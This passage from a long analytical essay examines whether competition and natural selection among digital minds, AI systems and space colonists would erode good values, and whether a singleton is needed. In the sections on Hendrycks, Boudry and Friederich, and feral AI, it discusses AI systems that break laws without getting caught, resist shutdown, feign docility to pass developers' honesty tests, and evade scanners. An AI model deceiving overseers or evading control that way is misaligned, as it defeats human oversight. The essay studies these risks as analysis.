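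Ownership has its own costs, because the owner has to make sure her workers serve her. Suppose supervision reduces her return by a tenth of a percentage point a year. Against rivals who need no supervision, her side's share would fall from half to 1 percent in about 4,600 years, or in 46 years if everything ran a hundred times faster. If supervision kept getting cheaper relative to wealth, the share could settle well above zero, as it did with shrinking spending. Her side's long-run share therefore depends heavily on whether one owner can supervise a million times as much property without a million times the effort.

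Managers matter more than accountants here, because an owner can check a sum, but an executive module that runs all her affairs may understand them much better than she does. A dishonest module has much more to gain if modules can own property, since it can quietly keep a little for itself and use it to buy more hardware and multiply. Bostrom thinks a singleton could restrict the ownership rights of non-eudaemonic entities. That restriction might matter more than his tax on outsourcing, because it would let eudaemonic agents keep the profits of outsourcing, while the tax would make outsourcing more expensive.

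Productive people can protect their property partly by refusing to work if someone takes it, while idle owners have only the law and whatever force they control. If machines also do the policing, the owners' security depends on whom those machines obey. Idle owners' property looks secure if they can verify that their machine guards are loyal, or if a government with no rivals enforces property rights, but precarious if they need the goodwill of guards who would do just as well without them.

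Competition between states could also undermine it, because a government might confiscate the wealth of idle owners to speed up growth. If those owners held half the economy and spent 1 percent of their wealth each year, confiscation could add half a percentage point to growth. If they spent only 0.01 percent, it would add 0.005 of a point. Patient owners would therefore give their own government very little reason to expropriate them for the sake of growth. Their restraint would not deter someone who simply wanted their property, and it would have made them richer targets.

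Good values could also slow growth by leading an agent to avoid causing suffering that a fitness-maximizer would ignore. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that some very useful algorithms might resemble the pain programs in our own brains closely enough to suffer. If the most productive workers could suffer, an owner with good values would have to choose between making them suffer and accepting a lower return. If she accepted the lower return forever, she would grow more slowly because of her values, as Bostrom supposes.

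### Would altruism survive?

In the same essay, Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, thinks selection may eliminate concern for the powerless, because the strong benefit from it only where firm and lasting social pressure rewards it. He says that forces have historically seized control because they were best at exerting their power. He also expects those who keep developing advanced technology to eventually hold most of the world's power and, because of how they gained it, to have strong desires to develop AI and colonize space.

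This last point is a problem for Christiano's claim that selection is neutral between goals. Someone who wants a galaxy of happy people can expand first and decide the details later. Someone who objects to expansion itself, perhaps because she expects it to multiply suffering, would find this much harder. She could acquire resources to restrain others, but every step would require her to promote what she was trying to prevent. People whose goals can be served by growth therefore have an advantage over equally patient people who object to it.

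Tomasik and Christiano mostly have different kinds of altruism in mind. Wanting others to flourish in a million years barely slows growth now, but refusing to exploit a weak neighbour today means giving up whatever one would have gained, so a stronger rival that exploits everyone it can will grow faster. Selection could therefore preserve a plan to be kind eventually while eliminating kindness in the meantime. A civilization that had practised cruelty for a million years seems unlikely to carry out that plan.

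Competition can also favour cooperation. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, observes a frequent trend towards it, as in multicellular organisms and human societies, and says it is unclear whether competition or a unified government will determine the future. This kind of cooperation protects those who have something to offer. The cells of a body work together because they share a fate, but their cooperation doesn't protect the animals the body eats. Agents who are weak and have nothing to offer would still have to rely on altruism, or on a law that the powerful couldn't repeal. Tomasik also expects that suffering, the problem he cares about most, would probably continue even if competition ended.

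### The version of the premise that survives

Bostrom is right that eudaemonic agents would lose almost their entire share to rivals if they, unlike those rivals, insisted on spending a fixed fraction of their wealth on living well or accepted a permanently lower return to do their work themselves. Most people alive today would probably do the same as these agents. But he has not shown that good values themselves slow growth. If property is secure and workers are loyal, agents who care about love and philosophy can invest nearly as much as a fitness-maximizer and keep a substantial share forever.

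A very limited singleton might be enough for agents like these. In the earlier example, a singleton that prevented only violence and theft could not stop the eudaemonic share from shrinking, because the growth rates were fixed at 2 and 3 percent. Patient owners could close that gap themselves, so they would need protection from robbery but no subsidy. A strong defensive advantage could provide that protection without a singleton.

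Without such security, patience may not help much. Any wealth a power spent on music would be unavailable for defence, so it would put the music off until the danger had passed. If the danger never passed, a world of agents who sincerely meant to enjoy themselves later could be as drab as All-Work-And-No-Fun.

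## Whether selection would act on digital minds

Supporters and opponents of a singleton both need to know how natural selection would work on digital minds, which are computer files that people could copy exactly, edit and merge. A patient agent can keep its share of the future only if it still has the same values in ten thousand years, and a singleton can restrain competition only if its own officials and colonies don't start competing with one another.

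### The Price equation

Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are enough for some selection, but they don't determine how much. Biologists calculate that with the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

An individual's relative fitness is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance is the average, over all individuals, of the individual's difference from average fitness multiplied by its difference from the average trait value.

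Suppose there are 100 uploads. Half play for four hours a day and half never play, so the average is two hours. After a month, each player has left one successor (itself) and each non-player has left three (itself and two copies). The average is two successors, so relative fitness is 0.5 for players and 1.5 for non-players. Multiplying each group's deviation from average relative fitness by its deviation from average play gives (0.5 − 1) × (4 − 2) = −1 for players and (1.5 − 1) × (0 − 2) = −1 for non-players. The covariance is therefore −1, and average play falls from two hours to one. A head count gives the same answer, since the 50 players and 150 non-players play a total of 200 hours a day, an average of one hour each.

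This form of the equation assumes that successors inherit the trait exactly. Otherwise it needs a correction for any change between generations. Suppose the players persuade all 150 non-players to play for an hour a day. Selection lowers the average by one hour and persuasion raises it by three-quarters of an hour, so the new average is 1.75 hours. If the non-players took up an hour and twenty minutes a day instead, the average wouldn't fall at all that month.

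Selection can also be very weak even when a trait perfectly predicts who reproduces more. If players left 1.999 successors on average and non-players left 2.001, average daily play would fall by less than four seconds each round.

### What evolution needs to build something new

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) responded to Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue forever. Metzger thought that limited resources, and competitors able to pass on their characteristics, were enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky used the Price equation to ask how much pressure they would produce.

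He argued that blind evolution can build complex adaptations only under much stricter conditions. The competitors must copy themselves very faithfully and differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce. The same traits must keep bringing success. New individuals must often replace a large part of the population, and these conditions must hold for many generations.

Life on Earth meets these conditions. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for it to spread and for other genes to build on it. Even so, evolution is slow and wasteful. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading to the whole population, and when it does, it takes roughly 768 generations.

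Companies mostly don't meet the conditions for cumulative selection. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate for only about four generations. Yudkowsky thinks the complicated features of companies come mainly from human intelligence, while bankruptcy just removes some of the failures. This is a good reason to expect selection among organizations to be rather poor at producing complex features.

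### Copying without errors

Digital minds could have the opposite problem, because their copies might be too accurate to produce the variation that evolution needs. An error-correcting code stores extra information that a machine can use to rebuild damaged data. A very simple one stores 7 and 5 together with their sum, 12. If the 5 becomes unreadable, the machine can recover it by subtracting 7 from 12. The majority vote among redundant copies that could protect a locked-in record is a cruder way to correct errors.

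A machine can also calculate a 256-bit fingerprint of a whole file and run only copies whose fingerprint matches. A randomly damaged copy would pass this check about once in 10^77 tries. By comparison, a human genome of three billion letters picks up about 30 errors per generation at the rate Yudkowsky gives for DNA.

Bostrom expects uploads to check that each copy is identical to the original before running it. He and Yudkowsky both mention encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines, so that changing a single digit would scramble all of the instructions. A mutation would then almost certainly break the machine rather than make it a better competitor.

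Some errors outside the instructions could still be passed on. Yudkowsky imagines a microscopic machine whose robot arm fails to attach one carbon atom, and which builds the same fault into its offspring. Suppose the fault lets the machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. Starting from one machine, the descendants would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after about 266 doublings. By then the faulty strain would have gained only about two parts in a million on the normal one, so the machines would run out of matter long before selection had a noticeable effect.

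But these checks protect only the stored file, and a mind changes as it runs. An upload that copies itself after a year of work passes on whatever changed in that year. If it has become cynical, a perfect copy will be cynical too. This is why Bostrom thinks new kinds of agents would still arise through learning, enhancement and borrowed mental modules, even if random mutation stopped completely.

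He suggests a partial remedy he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent would give someone it trusts the power to reverse the change. An upload could copy itself beforehand and appoint the copy to judge whether the new version had become something the old one would have rejected.

Whether a digital mind keeps its values as it improves depends largely on which version of it judges the improvements. Suppose each improvement preserves 99.5 percent of what the mind cares about, and the version from just before the improvement always approves it. After 1,000 improvements, less than 1 percent of the original concerns would remain. Exact copying makes it possible to keep the original mind as the judge and preserve its values forever, but after 1,000 improvements it might no longer understand what it was judging. It could reject anything it didn't understand, but might then fall behind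 rivals that accepted the improvements.

### Existing types and new ones

Selection among types that already exist needs no mutation. In the example with the players, every upload copied itself perfectly, and the average amount of play still fell by half. Perfect copying even helps selection here, because all of a hard worker's copies work just as hard.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about self-copying machines that stop only when a separate safety switch turns them off. If one machine produced offspring without a working switch, they could multiply exponentially. This would require only a single round of selection and no complicated new ability.

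Bostrom's argument requires much less of evolution than Yudkowsky's conditions do. If people alive today who want to maximize their fitness upload themselves, selection can increase their share of the population without any new traits evolving. Selection would stop once only the fastest-growing type was left, because the covariance between traits and fitness is zero when everyone is the same.

Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario could begin with existing workaholics, although even they probably enjoy success and some company, so the world they took over would be less bleak than the one he describes. His other scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, depends on detached mental modules that don't exist yet. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce them, but engineers could build them and customers could choose which to keep. Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore a strong objection to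 anyone who expects digital minds to evolve blindly into something strange, but a weak one to Bostrom, because intelligent designers could create his new types.

### Selfish machines or domestic animals?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks selection will act on AI systems well before anyone uploads a mind. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development will meet the three conditions for natural selection. Systems will vary because companies, armies and individuals will want different ones. They will inherit traits because developers will base new systems on old ones, or at least reuse their designs, data and training methods. And customers will adopt some systems more than others. He thinks AI systems could modify themselves so quickly that millions or billions of generations might pass within a human lifetime.

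Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught, which gives the second AI more options. Suppose a fraud would earn 100 and carries a fine of 300. If inspectors catch one fraud in five, the dishonest AI gains 40 on average, and rivals have a reason to copy it. If they catch half, it loses 50 on average, and the honest design does better.

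An AI that is hard for its owners to switch off will probably stay in use longer than one they can easily remove. Hendrycks also thinks competition has already made AI less transparent. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to learning systems, which performed better but were harder to understand.

He defines selfishness so broadly that an AI which takes over someone's job often counts as selfish. This makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but harder to conclude that they will fight us, because a machine can replace a worker without wanting anything, as a calculator does when it replaces a clerk.

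The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions cover any selection, including a breeder's choice of which dogs to mate. But his claim that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody breeds. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build and release (OpenAI built GPT-5 rather than leaving copies of GPT-4 to compete and reproduce), and they have good reasons to remove disobedient ones.

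AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because engineers can make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since armies may breed it for aggression, as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral".

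An intelligent AI might pretend to be docile so that developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to the Darwinian argument, but selfishness could arise in some other way, and selection could then preserve it. Developers can select only for what they observe, so if they keep the systems that pass a test for honesty, they will keep dishonest systems that are good at passing along with the honest ones.

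The comparison with dogs is probably more reassuring about human safety than about Bostrom's problem. Breeders select for the traits they want, which may have little to do with a good life for the animal. Farmers have bred chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. If employers selected digital workers for obedience and output, they might get minds that were harmless to people but enjoyed nothing, as in Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario.

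Breeders may also be subject to selection. A pet owner can safely choose a lazy dog, but a company that chooses slower AI for its users' sake may lose those users to a competitor. Intelligent selectors can choose good traits, as Boudry and Friederich say, but they can keep doing so only if it doesn't put them out of business. That was Bostrom's reason for wanting one power above all the competitors.

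### What happens when AI systems breed

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

In Tierra, a sandboxed digital world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody decided which should win. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that such experiments have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races. This is good evidence that selection can act on software, though the programs were nothing like minds.

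The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, works more like selective breeding. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. In each round, it picks an agent, uses a language model to modify it, and tests the new version on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 percent at the start. Evolution through random mutations could hardly have improved a complex program so much in 80 rounds, but here each change was an attempt at a better design. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, so they still decided which agents would be used to produce new ones.

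Müller and colleagues object that animal breeders select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may affect this. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has a very narrow goal and no conception of its own situation, so it is weak evidence about whether people could control an agent that runs a company.

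They also point out that when anyone can download and modify an AI system, thousands of people select for different things, and some of them want offensive weapons. Boudry says this is still breeding, just as villagers bred dogs without a central plan. Many breeders with different tastes might even prevent one dangerous type from spreading everywhere. That seems right as long as their tastes differ. If most of them want whatever makes the most money, they may all choose much the same thing.

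Trying to eliminate feral AI systems could make them harder to catch. Suppose there are a million, and one is invisible to the available scanners. A purge destroys 99.9 percent of the others, leaving about 1,000 ordinary systems and the invisible one. If they multiply back to a million and people repeat the purge, about half the survivors will be invisible. If they multiply back again, 99.9 percent of those that survive a third purge will be invisible, even if no system ever mutates.

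Boudry accepts this danger but expects an arms race without a final winner, as with computer viruses, in which obedient AI systems would help to hunt the feral ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want stronger protection. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they recommend that AI reproduction remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". Making every country comply would require an authority able to inspect any computer in the world, which is one of the most important powers a singleton would have.

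### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control over which AIs are selected without any AI escaping human control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas. As AI systems take over these jobs, institutions will have less need to consider what humans want. This could happen through small steps that each seem sensible, even if no AI system wants power.

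The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could use that money to lobby for laws that suited them, and a government funded mainly by taxes on those companies would depend less on its voters. AI-written media could then make the new arrangement seem normal. Each institution would still have people formally in charge, but if they slowed it down to protect human interests, it might fall behind.

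Their argument fills a gap in the comparison with domestication by explaining how people could keep making every individual choice and still lose control of the result. It requires only that institutions compete and that the successful ones expand or attract imitators. Yudkowsky's doubts about selection among companies apply here too, since institutions inherit their traits poorly. But they can copy a profitable practice from a rival within months, and almost any of them could copy a rival that replaced workers with cheaper AI. The argument doesn't show that institutions must continue in this direction forever, since voters who noticed early enough could change the rules while they still had the power.

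Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global and economic coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI. Like Bostrom, he wants to reduce competition as well as build better competitors.

### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton has no outside rivals, but its parts could compete. Suppose its security agencies get larger budgets when they report more threats. An agency that exaggerates will grow and train more officials, who learn to exaggerate too. After enough budget rounds, most security officials may come from exaggerating agencies, even if nobody intended this.

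The Price equation suggests several ways to prevent this. The singleton could make reproduction equal, for example by giving every digital mind a licence for one replacement per century. All the minds would then have the same fitness, so the covariance would be zero whatever they were like. This wouldn't require officials to judge anyone's values, but they would have to find unlicensed copies, and wealth could still become concentrated among those who cared only about growth. Or the singleton could prevent inheritance by staffing every office with fresh copies from a fixed archive, so an agency couldn't pass its habits on to new recruits. It could also make everyone alike, but that would create something close to the fossilized world Bostrom wants to avoid.

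He prefers to let variety continue and use taxes to change what is profitable. The repeated purges show a weakness in this plan. If the authorities catch most tax evaders, they will select for the ones they can't catch. A singleton would have to make evasion nearly impossible, or make compliance profitable enough that evaders grew no faster than anyone else.

### Colonies that want to obey

A central power could not police colonies across interstellar distances by command. If a colony 1,000 light-years away rebelled, news of it would take 1,000 years to reach the centre, and a fleet would need at least another 1,000 years to arrive. By then, a colony that doubled its strength every century would be about a million times stronger.

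Colonies would therefore have to police themselves, so Bostrom wants colonizers to have a built-in, inherited desire to obey. He adds that safety standards should improve along with technology, so that the probability of defection approaches zero.

The chance that a new colony turns out disloyal also has to approach zero quickly enough. Suppose the number of colonies doubles each generation and every new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of disloyalty. After 20 generations, the singleton has founded about a million colonies, and the chance of at least one defection is about 65 percent. If better standards halved the risk per colony each generation, the doubling of colonies would cancel the improvement. Every generation would carry the same small risk, and a defection would eventually become almost certain. If the risk per colony instead fell to a quarter each generation, the chance of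 any defection ever occurring would be about two in a million. These figures assume that colonies fail independently, but a flaw in the original design could make them all disloyal at once.

A single disloyal colony need not be fatal, since loyal neighbours could contain it if they noticed in time. Selection among the loyal colonies might be harder to stop. Suppose the law allows colonies to expand "at a reasonable rate". Those that interpret this generously will found more colonies and pass on their interpretation, so after many generations most colonies may interpret the law generously while sincerely obeying it. The singleton could reduce this danger by writing precise laws, or by having the same stored judge interpret them everywhere. But the laws would have to suit conditions their drafters had never seen.

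### Meeting another civilization

A singleton would stop being one, by Bostrom's definition, if it came within reach of an independent civilization. His argument against relying on a local power would then apply to it. If it had spent a million years protecting music and friendship while the other civilization pursued growth and weapons, it might be too weak to defend itself.

A singleton could plan to live well until it saw a rival and then rearm, but it might not have much warning. If a hostile civilization set out from a million light-years away at half the speed of light, its first signals would arrive a million years before its ships, but at 99 percent of the speed of light the gap would be only about 10,000 years. That might be plenty for a society that can rebuild its economy in a decade, but only if it is watching the right part of the sky.

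Distance could also favour the defenders. A tiny probe can cross space and build a colony from local materials, but there is no comparably easy way to move a whole civilization's resources to a distant border. A singleton that had stored energy and weapons near its edge might hold off a much larger rival. Life in its interior could even remain comfortable, though selection would then favour ruthlessness in the border colonies.

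Selection among civilizations would probably be limited. If they meet rarely and don't produce new civilizations that resemble them, there won't be the many rounds that Yudkowsky says selection requires. A few encounters could still eliminate peaceful civilizations that had neglected their defences. Nobody knows whether any other civilizations are within reach, so a singleton would have to decide how much happiness to give up for protection against a danger that might not exist.

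### Reliable copying helps both sides

Bostrom's argument assumes that values are unstable under competition but stable inside a singleton. He distrusts the free market partly because eudaemonic agents' values may drift. But a singleton that settles the galaxy must give its colonizers a desire to obey that survives copying, learning and enhancement for millions of years. If engineers could make obedience to a constitution last that long, they could probably make a love of friendship last too.

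Competing eudaemonic families could then keep their values without a ruler. They could save and invest patiently, confident that their heirs would still care about what they were saving for. If nobody could preserve values so reliably, these families would need a singleton more, but a singleton spread over many stars would probably break up.

Bostrom has some possible replies. A singleton confined to one planet could correct disloyal officials quickly, so their minds wouldn't have to be as reliable as those of a galactic singleton's officials. The planetary singleton could also ban the enhancements most likely to change people's values, while competing families might have to accept them to keep up. Obedience to a few precise laws could also be easier to preserve than a love of friendship, which people may have trouble defining.

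Reliable copying would also help fitness-maximizers preserve their single-mindedness, and it would not stop them from robbing everyone else. Rival powers might use the same technology to build guards that kept to a treaty, but each would have to prove to the others that its guards were loyal to the treaty, whereas a singleton would only have to satisfy itself. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest if engineers learn to make minds that keep their values before rivals learn to verify the values of each other's minds, and if attackers can easily take what their neighbours own.

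## Whether a race for space would waste it

Almost everything in the universe is still unclaimed. A race for these resources, the cosmic commons, could use up much of what the racers hoped to claim, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton. The race could also leave the frontier settled by those who care only about speed. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the other.

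### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlement as a series of hops. A small craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star and grows a colony from local material. The colony later launches seeds of its own. His conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody enforces property rights in an empty system, so the first seed to land there owns it. (It would be hard to police settlers who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.)
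- Colonists differ in what they want, or their wants change over time, and each colony can act on its own preferences.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The wave of settlement has travelled far enough for selection to decide who is at the front.

Under these conditions, the front belongs to the colonists who can keep up the highest average speed. That depends on more than how fast a seed flies, because colonies also need time to grow. Let *x* be the length of a hop and *T* the time from one landing to the next, including the wait before launch. The colonists' average speed is then *x*/*T*. Let *G* be the number of seeds a colony launches, divided by the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. Colonists at the leading edge must

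maximize *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

In words, they advance as fast as they can without dying out.

Suppose (with invented figures) that seeds fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light, and that one in 1,000 survives. If each colony waits 100 years before launching 1,000 seeds, it founds one successor, and the wave of colonies advances 50 light-years every 200 years. If each colony waits 150 years, it can launch 100,000 seeds and found 100 successors, but the wave advances 50 light-years only every 250 years. After 10,000 years, the colonies that wait 100 years have spread 2,500 light-years and those that wait 150 have spread 2,000, so the first group reaches every new star first.

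On average, exactly one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the front survives to found another colony. If two survived, colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther without dying out. Those who did would pull ahead, until an average of only one seed survived. A colony at the front may therefore turn everything it can quickly reach into seeds, nearly all of which are lost on the way.

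Shielding could make this even more extravagant. If the danger is the same in every light-year, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. Hanson concludes that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that face half the danger. A colony should therefore be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each shielded seed.

### What the fire leaves

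Hanson compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that turns most of the easy kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry want only resources that support fast growth, and collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson was trying to explain how such a wave could have passed this way long ago and still left all the apparently unused matter and starlight that astronomers see.

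The picture of a burnt universe can therefore mislead, because colonists might use up only the most easily used resources and leave most of the rest. Hanson's model doesn't estimate how much they would consume. It does predict that colonists who fell behind would try to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilizations, but this assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson leaves property rights, other coordination among colonies, and drift in preferences for future research.

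He also allows for a second, slower wave of colonists who want different things and could live on what the first wave left. If both waves started from the same place, a second wave moving at 79 percent of the first's speed would cover about half as much volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Eudaemonic settlers might do quite well in a second wave if stragglers from the first let them in.

If the model is right about the colonization front, nobody could catch and stop the fastest colonists, so a singleton could prevent the waste only if it existed before they set out.

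### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that settlers with good values needn't fall behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they put off pursuing welfare until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

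The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry their purpose with them. But a self-copying probe already needs an AI, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives at the end, or simply to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to that. Since the probe also carries engines, fuel and a factory, Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

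10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-year.

At nearly the speed of light, that is less than four days' travel. Chance factors, such as the distances between stars and which probes hit a meteorite, would matter far more.

The Locusts' tiny advantage doesn't have time to grow, because the race can only go so far. Space is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so nothing we launch could ever reach those beyond a certain distance. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit at galaxies now about 15 billion light-years away. In an endless universe, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would long since have surrounded them.

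The number of hops matters too, because selection acts once per generation. A trait that gave colonists 10 percent more successors per hop would increase their numbers relative to everyone else's by 21 percent after two hops, but more than 10^41-fold after a thousand. Hanson's model has many short hops. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described a plan with very few hops, and therefore very few rounds of selection. A civilization would use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes would then repeat the process to settle the stars inside.

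In the comments under Shulman's essay, Hanson agreed that people who held a large share of the front at the start could end up with a large share of whatever hadn't burned. But they would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own ends only when it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. That seems right, but humans would still have to pay for the probes, and most of the benefits would come billions of years later. Locusts might have even more trouble raising the money, since few people would be excited by a plan to spread for its own sake.

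Shulman's argument does more to show who could win the race than to show that racing would waste little. He accepted that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as doing so made them noticeably faster and the extra speed was worth more to them than the resources. They would stop as the universe filled up, because they would have no reason to burn the last stars with nothing left to reach.

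He also pointed out that an even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. For someone who values the future in proportion to the resources that go to good lives, a singleton formed beforehand could then at most double the future's value. That would be an enormous gain, but much less than the difference between a good future and an empty one. The singleton would matter more if the Eudaimonians started with less, and could give them a hundred times as much if they held only 1 percent of the front.

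### Dai's contest

The computer engineer Wei Dai is less convinced that competitors would avoid waste. In a later online exchange about Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, he argued that settling space isn't a contest for a fixed prize, because the contestants can burn the prize. To show this, he described two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of the first galaxy to burn on colonization, and they divide the second in proportion to what they burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

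(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first part is what A has left of the old galaxy, and the second is A's share of the new one.

If B burns 0.25 and A burns nothing, A keeps its 0.5 and wins nothing. A ends with about 0.69 if it burns 0.1, 0.75 if it burns 0.25, and only 0.67 if it burns everything. A's best choice is where the derivative of its final amount with respect to *a* is zero, which gives *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so *a* = *b*, and the equation becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1, or *a* = 0.25.

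Each player therefore burns half of what it owns. They divide the new galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to divide it evenly, each would have had 1.

Adding players increases the waste, though this result extends Dai's model and is not part of it. If *n* players each start with 1/*n* of the first galaxy, each burns (*n* − 1)/*n*² of a galaxy, so together they burn (*n* − 1)/*n*.

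| Players | Total burned, in galaxies | Share of the two galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 49.5% |

The top row gives the simplest argument for a singleton. But a hundred players would also burn nothing if they had an agreement they could enforce.

The loss over a whole expansion depends on how far the players go at each step. Suppose ten players spread outwards from one point and treat every step as a separate contest of this kind. If each step doubles the radius of settled space, the new territory is seven times as large as the old, and each player does best by burning everything it has. But the old territory is only an eighth of the new total, so they lose 12.5 percent. If each step adds 10 percent to the radius, they lose about 75 percent, because they keep burning what they have only just won. Longer steps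 would therefore reduce both the waste and the number of rounds of selection.

All these figures assume that a player who burns more will win more.

### Does burning more win more?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in the same exchange. He thought a player could send a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously. Dai replied that the energy a probe needs grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light, and that a probe must also carry the means to slow down.

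Special relativity gives the cost of extra speed:

| Speed, as a fraction of light's | Energy needed, in multiples of the probe's own mass-energy | Years behind a light beam after 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.99999 | 223 | 1 |

Each extra nine takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as many years. In a race, though, a one-year lead could matter as much as a thousand-year lead, because the first to land gets the system. Another participant thought the advantage would stop being meaningful after some number of nines, which would be true for someone who only wanted to get there.

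Dust and gas might still stop the escalation. At these speeds the thin gas between stars hits a probe like a beam of protons, and a grain of dust causes an explosion. Sandberg calculates that a cube-shaped probe one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster, and heavy shielding would help against dust, but he expects every design to reach a limit.

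By Sandberg's figures, the mass-energy of one solar system could send about 5.4 × 10^19 kilograms of probes to each of ten billion stars at 96 percent of the speed of light. He concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would take only a tiny part of the resources it could reach. This is good evidence against the idea that a race for speed alone would use up most of the universe.

It is weaker evidence against Dai's contest, where the players could waste resources on sending more craft instead of faster ones, because physics limits numbers much less than speed. Sandberg says that once everyone flies at the speed limit, a competitor may gamble by sending more and more probes as "lottery tickets". Dai also mentions warships and escorts.

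The most direct objection to the wildfire is in a reply attributed to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after spending some time on the question, he lowered the probability he gave this to about 30 percent. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never try to estimate the fraction lost and are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth.

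For example, the racers might use most of the light that stars gave off during the race. The Sun should shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a 100,000-year race that used all of its light would use one part in 50,000 of what remained. The fraction would be far smaller for the smallest stars, which last for trillions of years. Ord also thought that settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little time for locust-like behaviour to evolve. He considered such behaviour a bit more of a problem for settlement between galaxies.

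Dai asked whether settlers would have to wait for stars to burn. If they could convert a star's mass directly into energy, perhaps with small black holes, they could use the whole star for the next stage of the race. One of Ord's reasons for doubt was the difficulty of using up a star quickly. So they disagree partly about engineering that nobody can yet test, and Ord said that we are quite ignorant about the whole subject. But even a 30 percent chance of losing most of a galaxy is a very good reason to try to agree on rules before anyone sets out.

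### The richest racer may take everything

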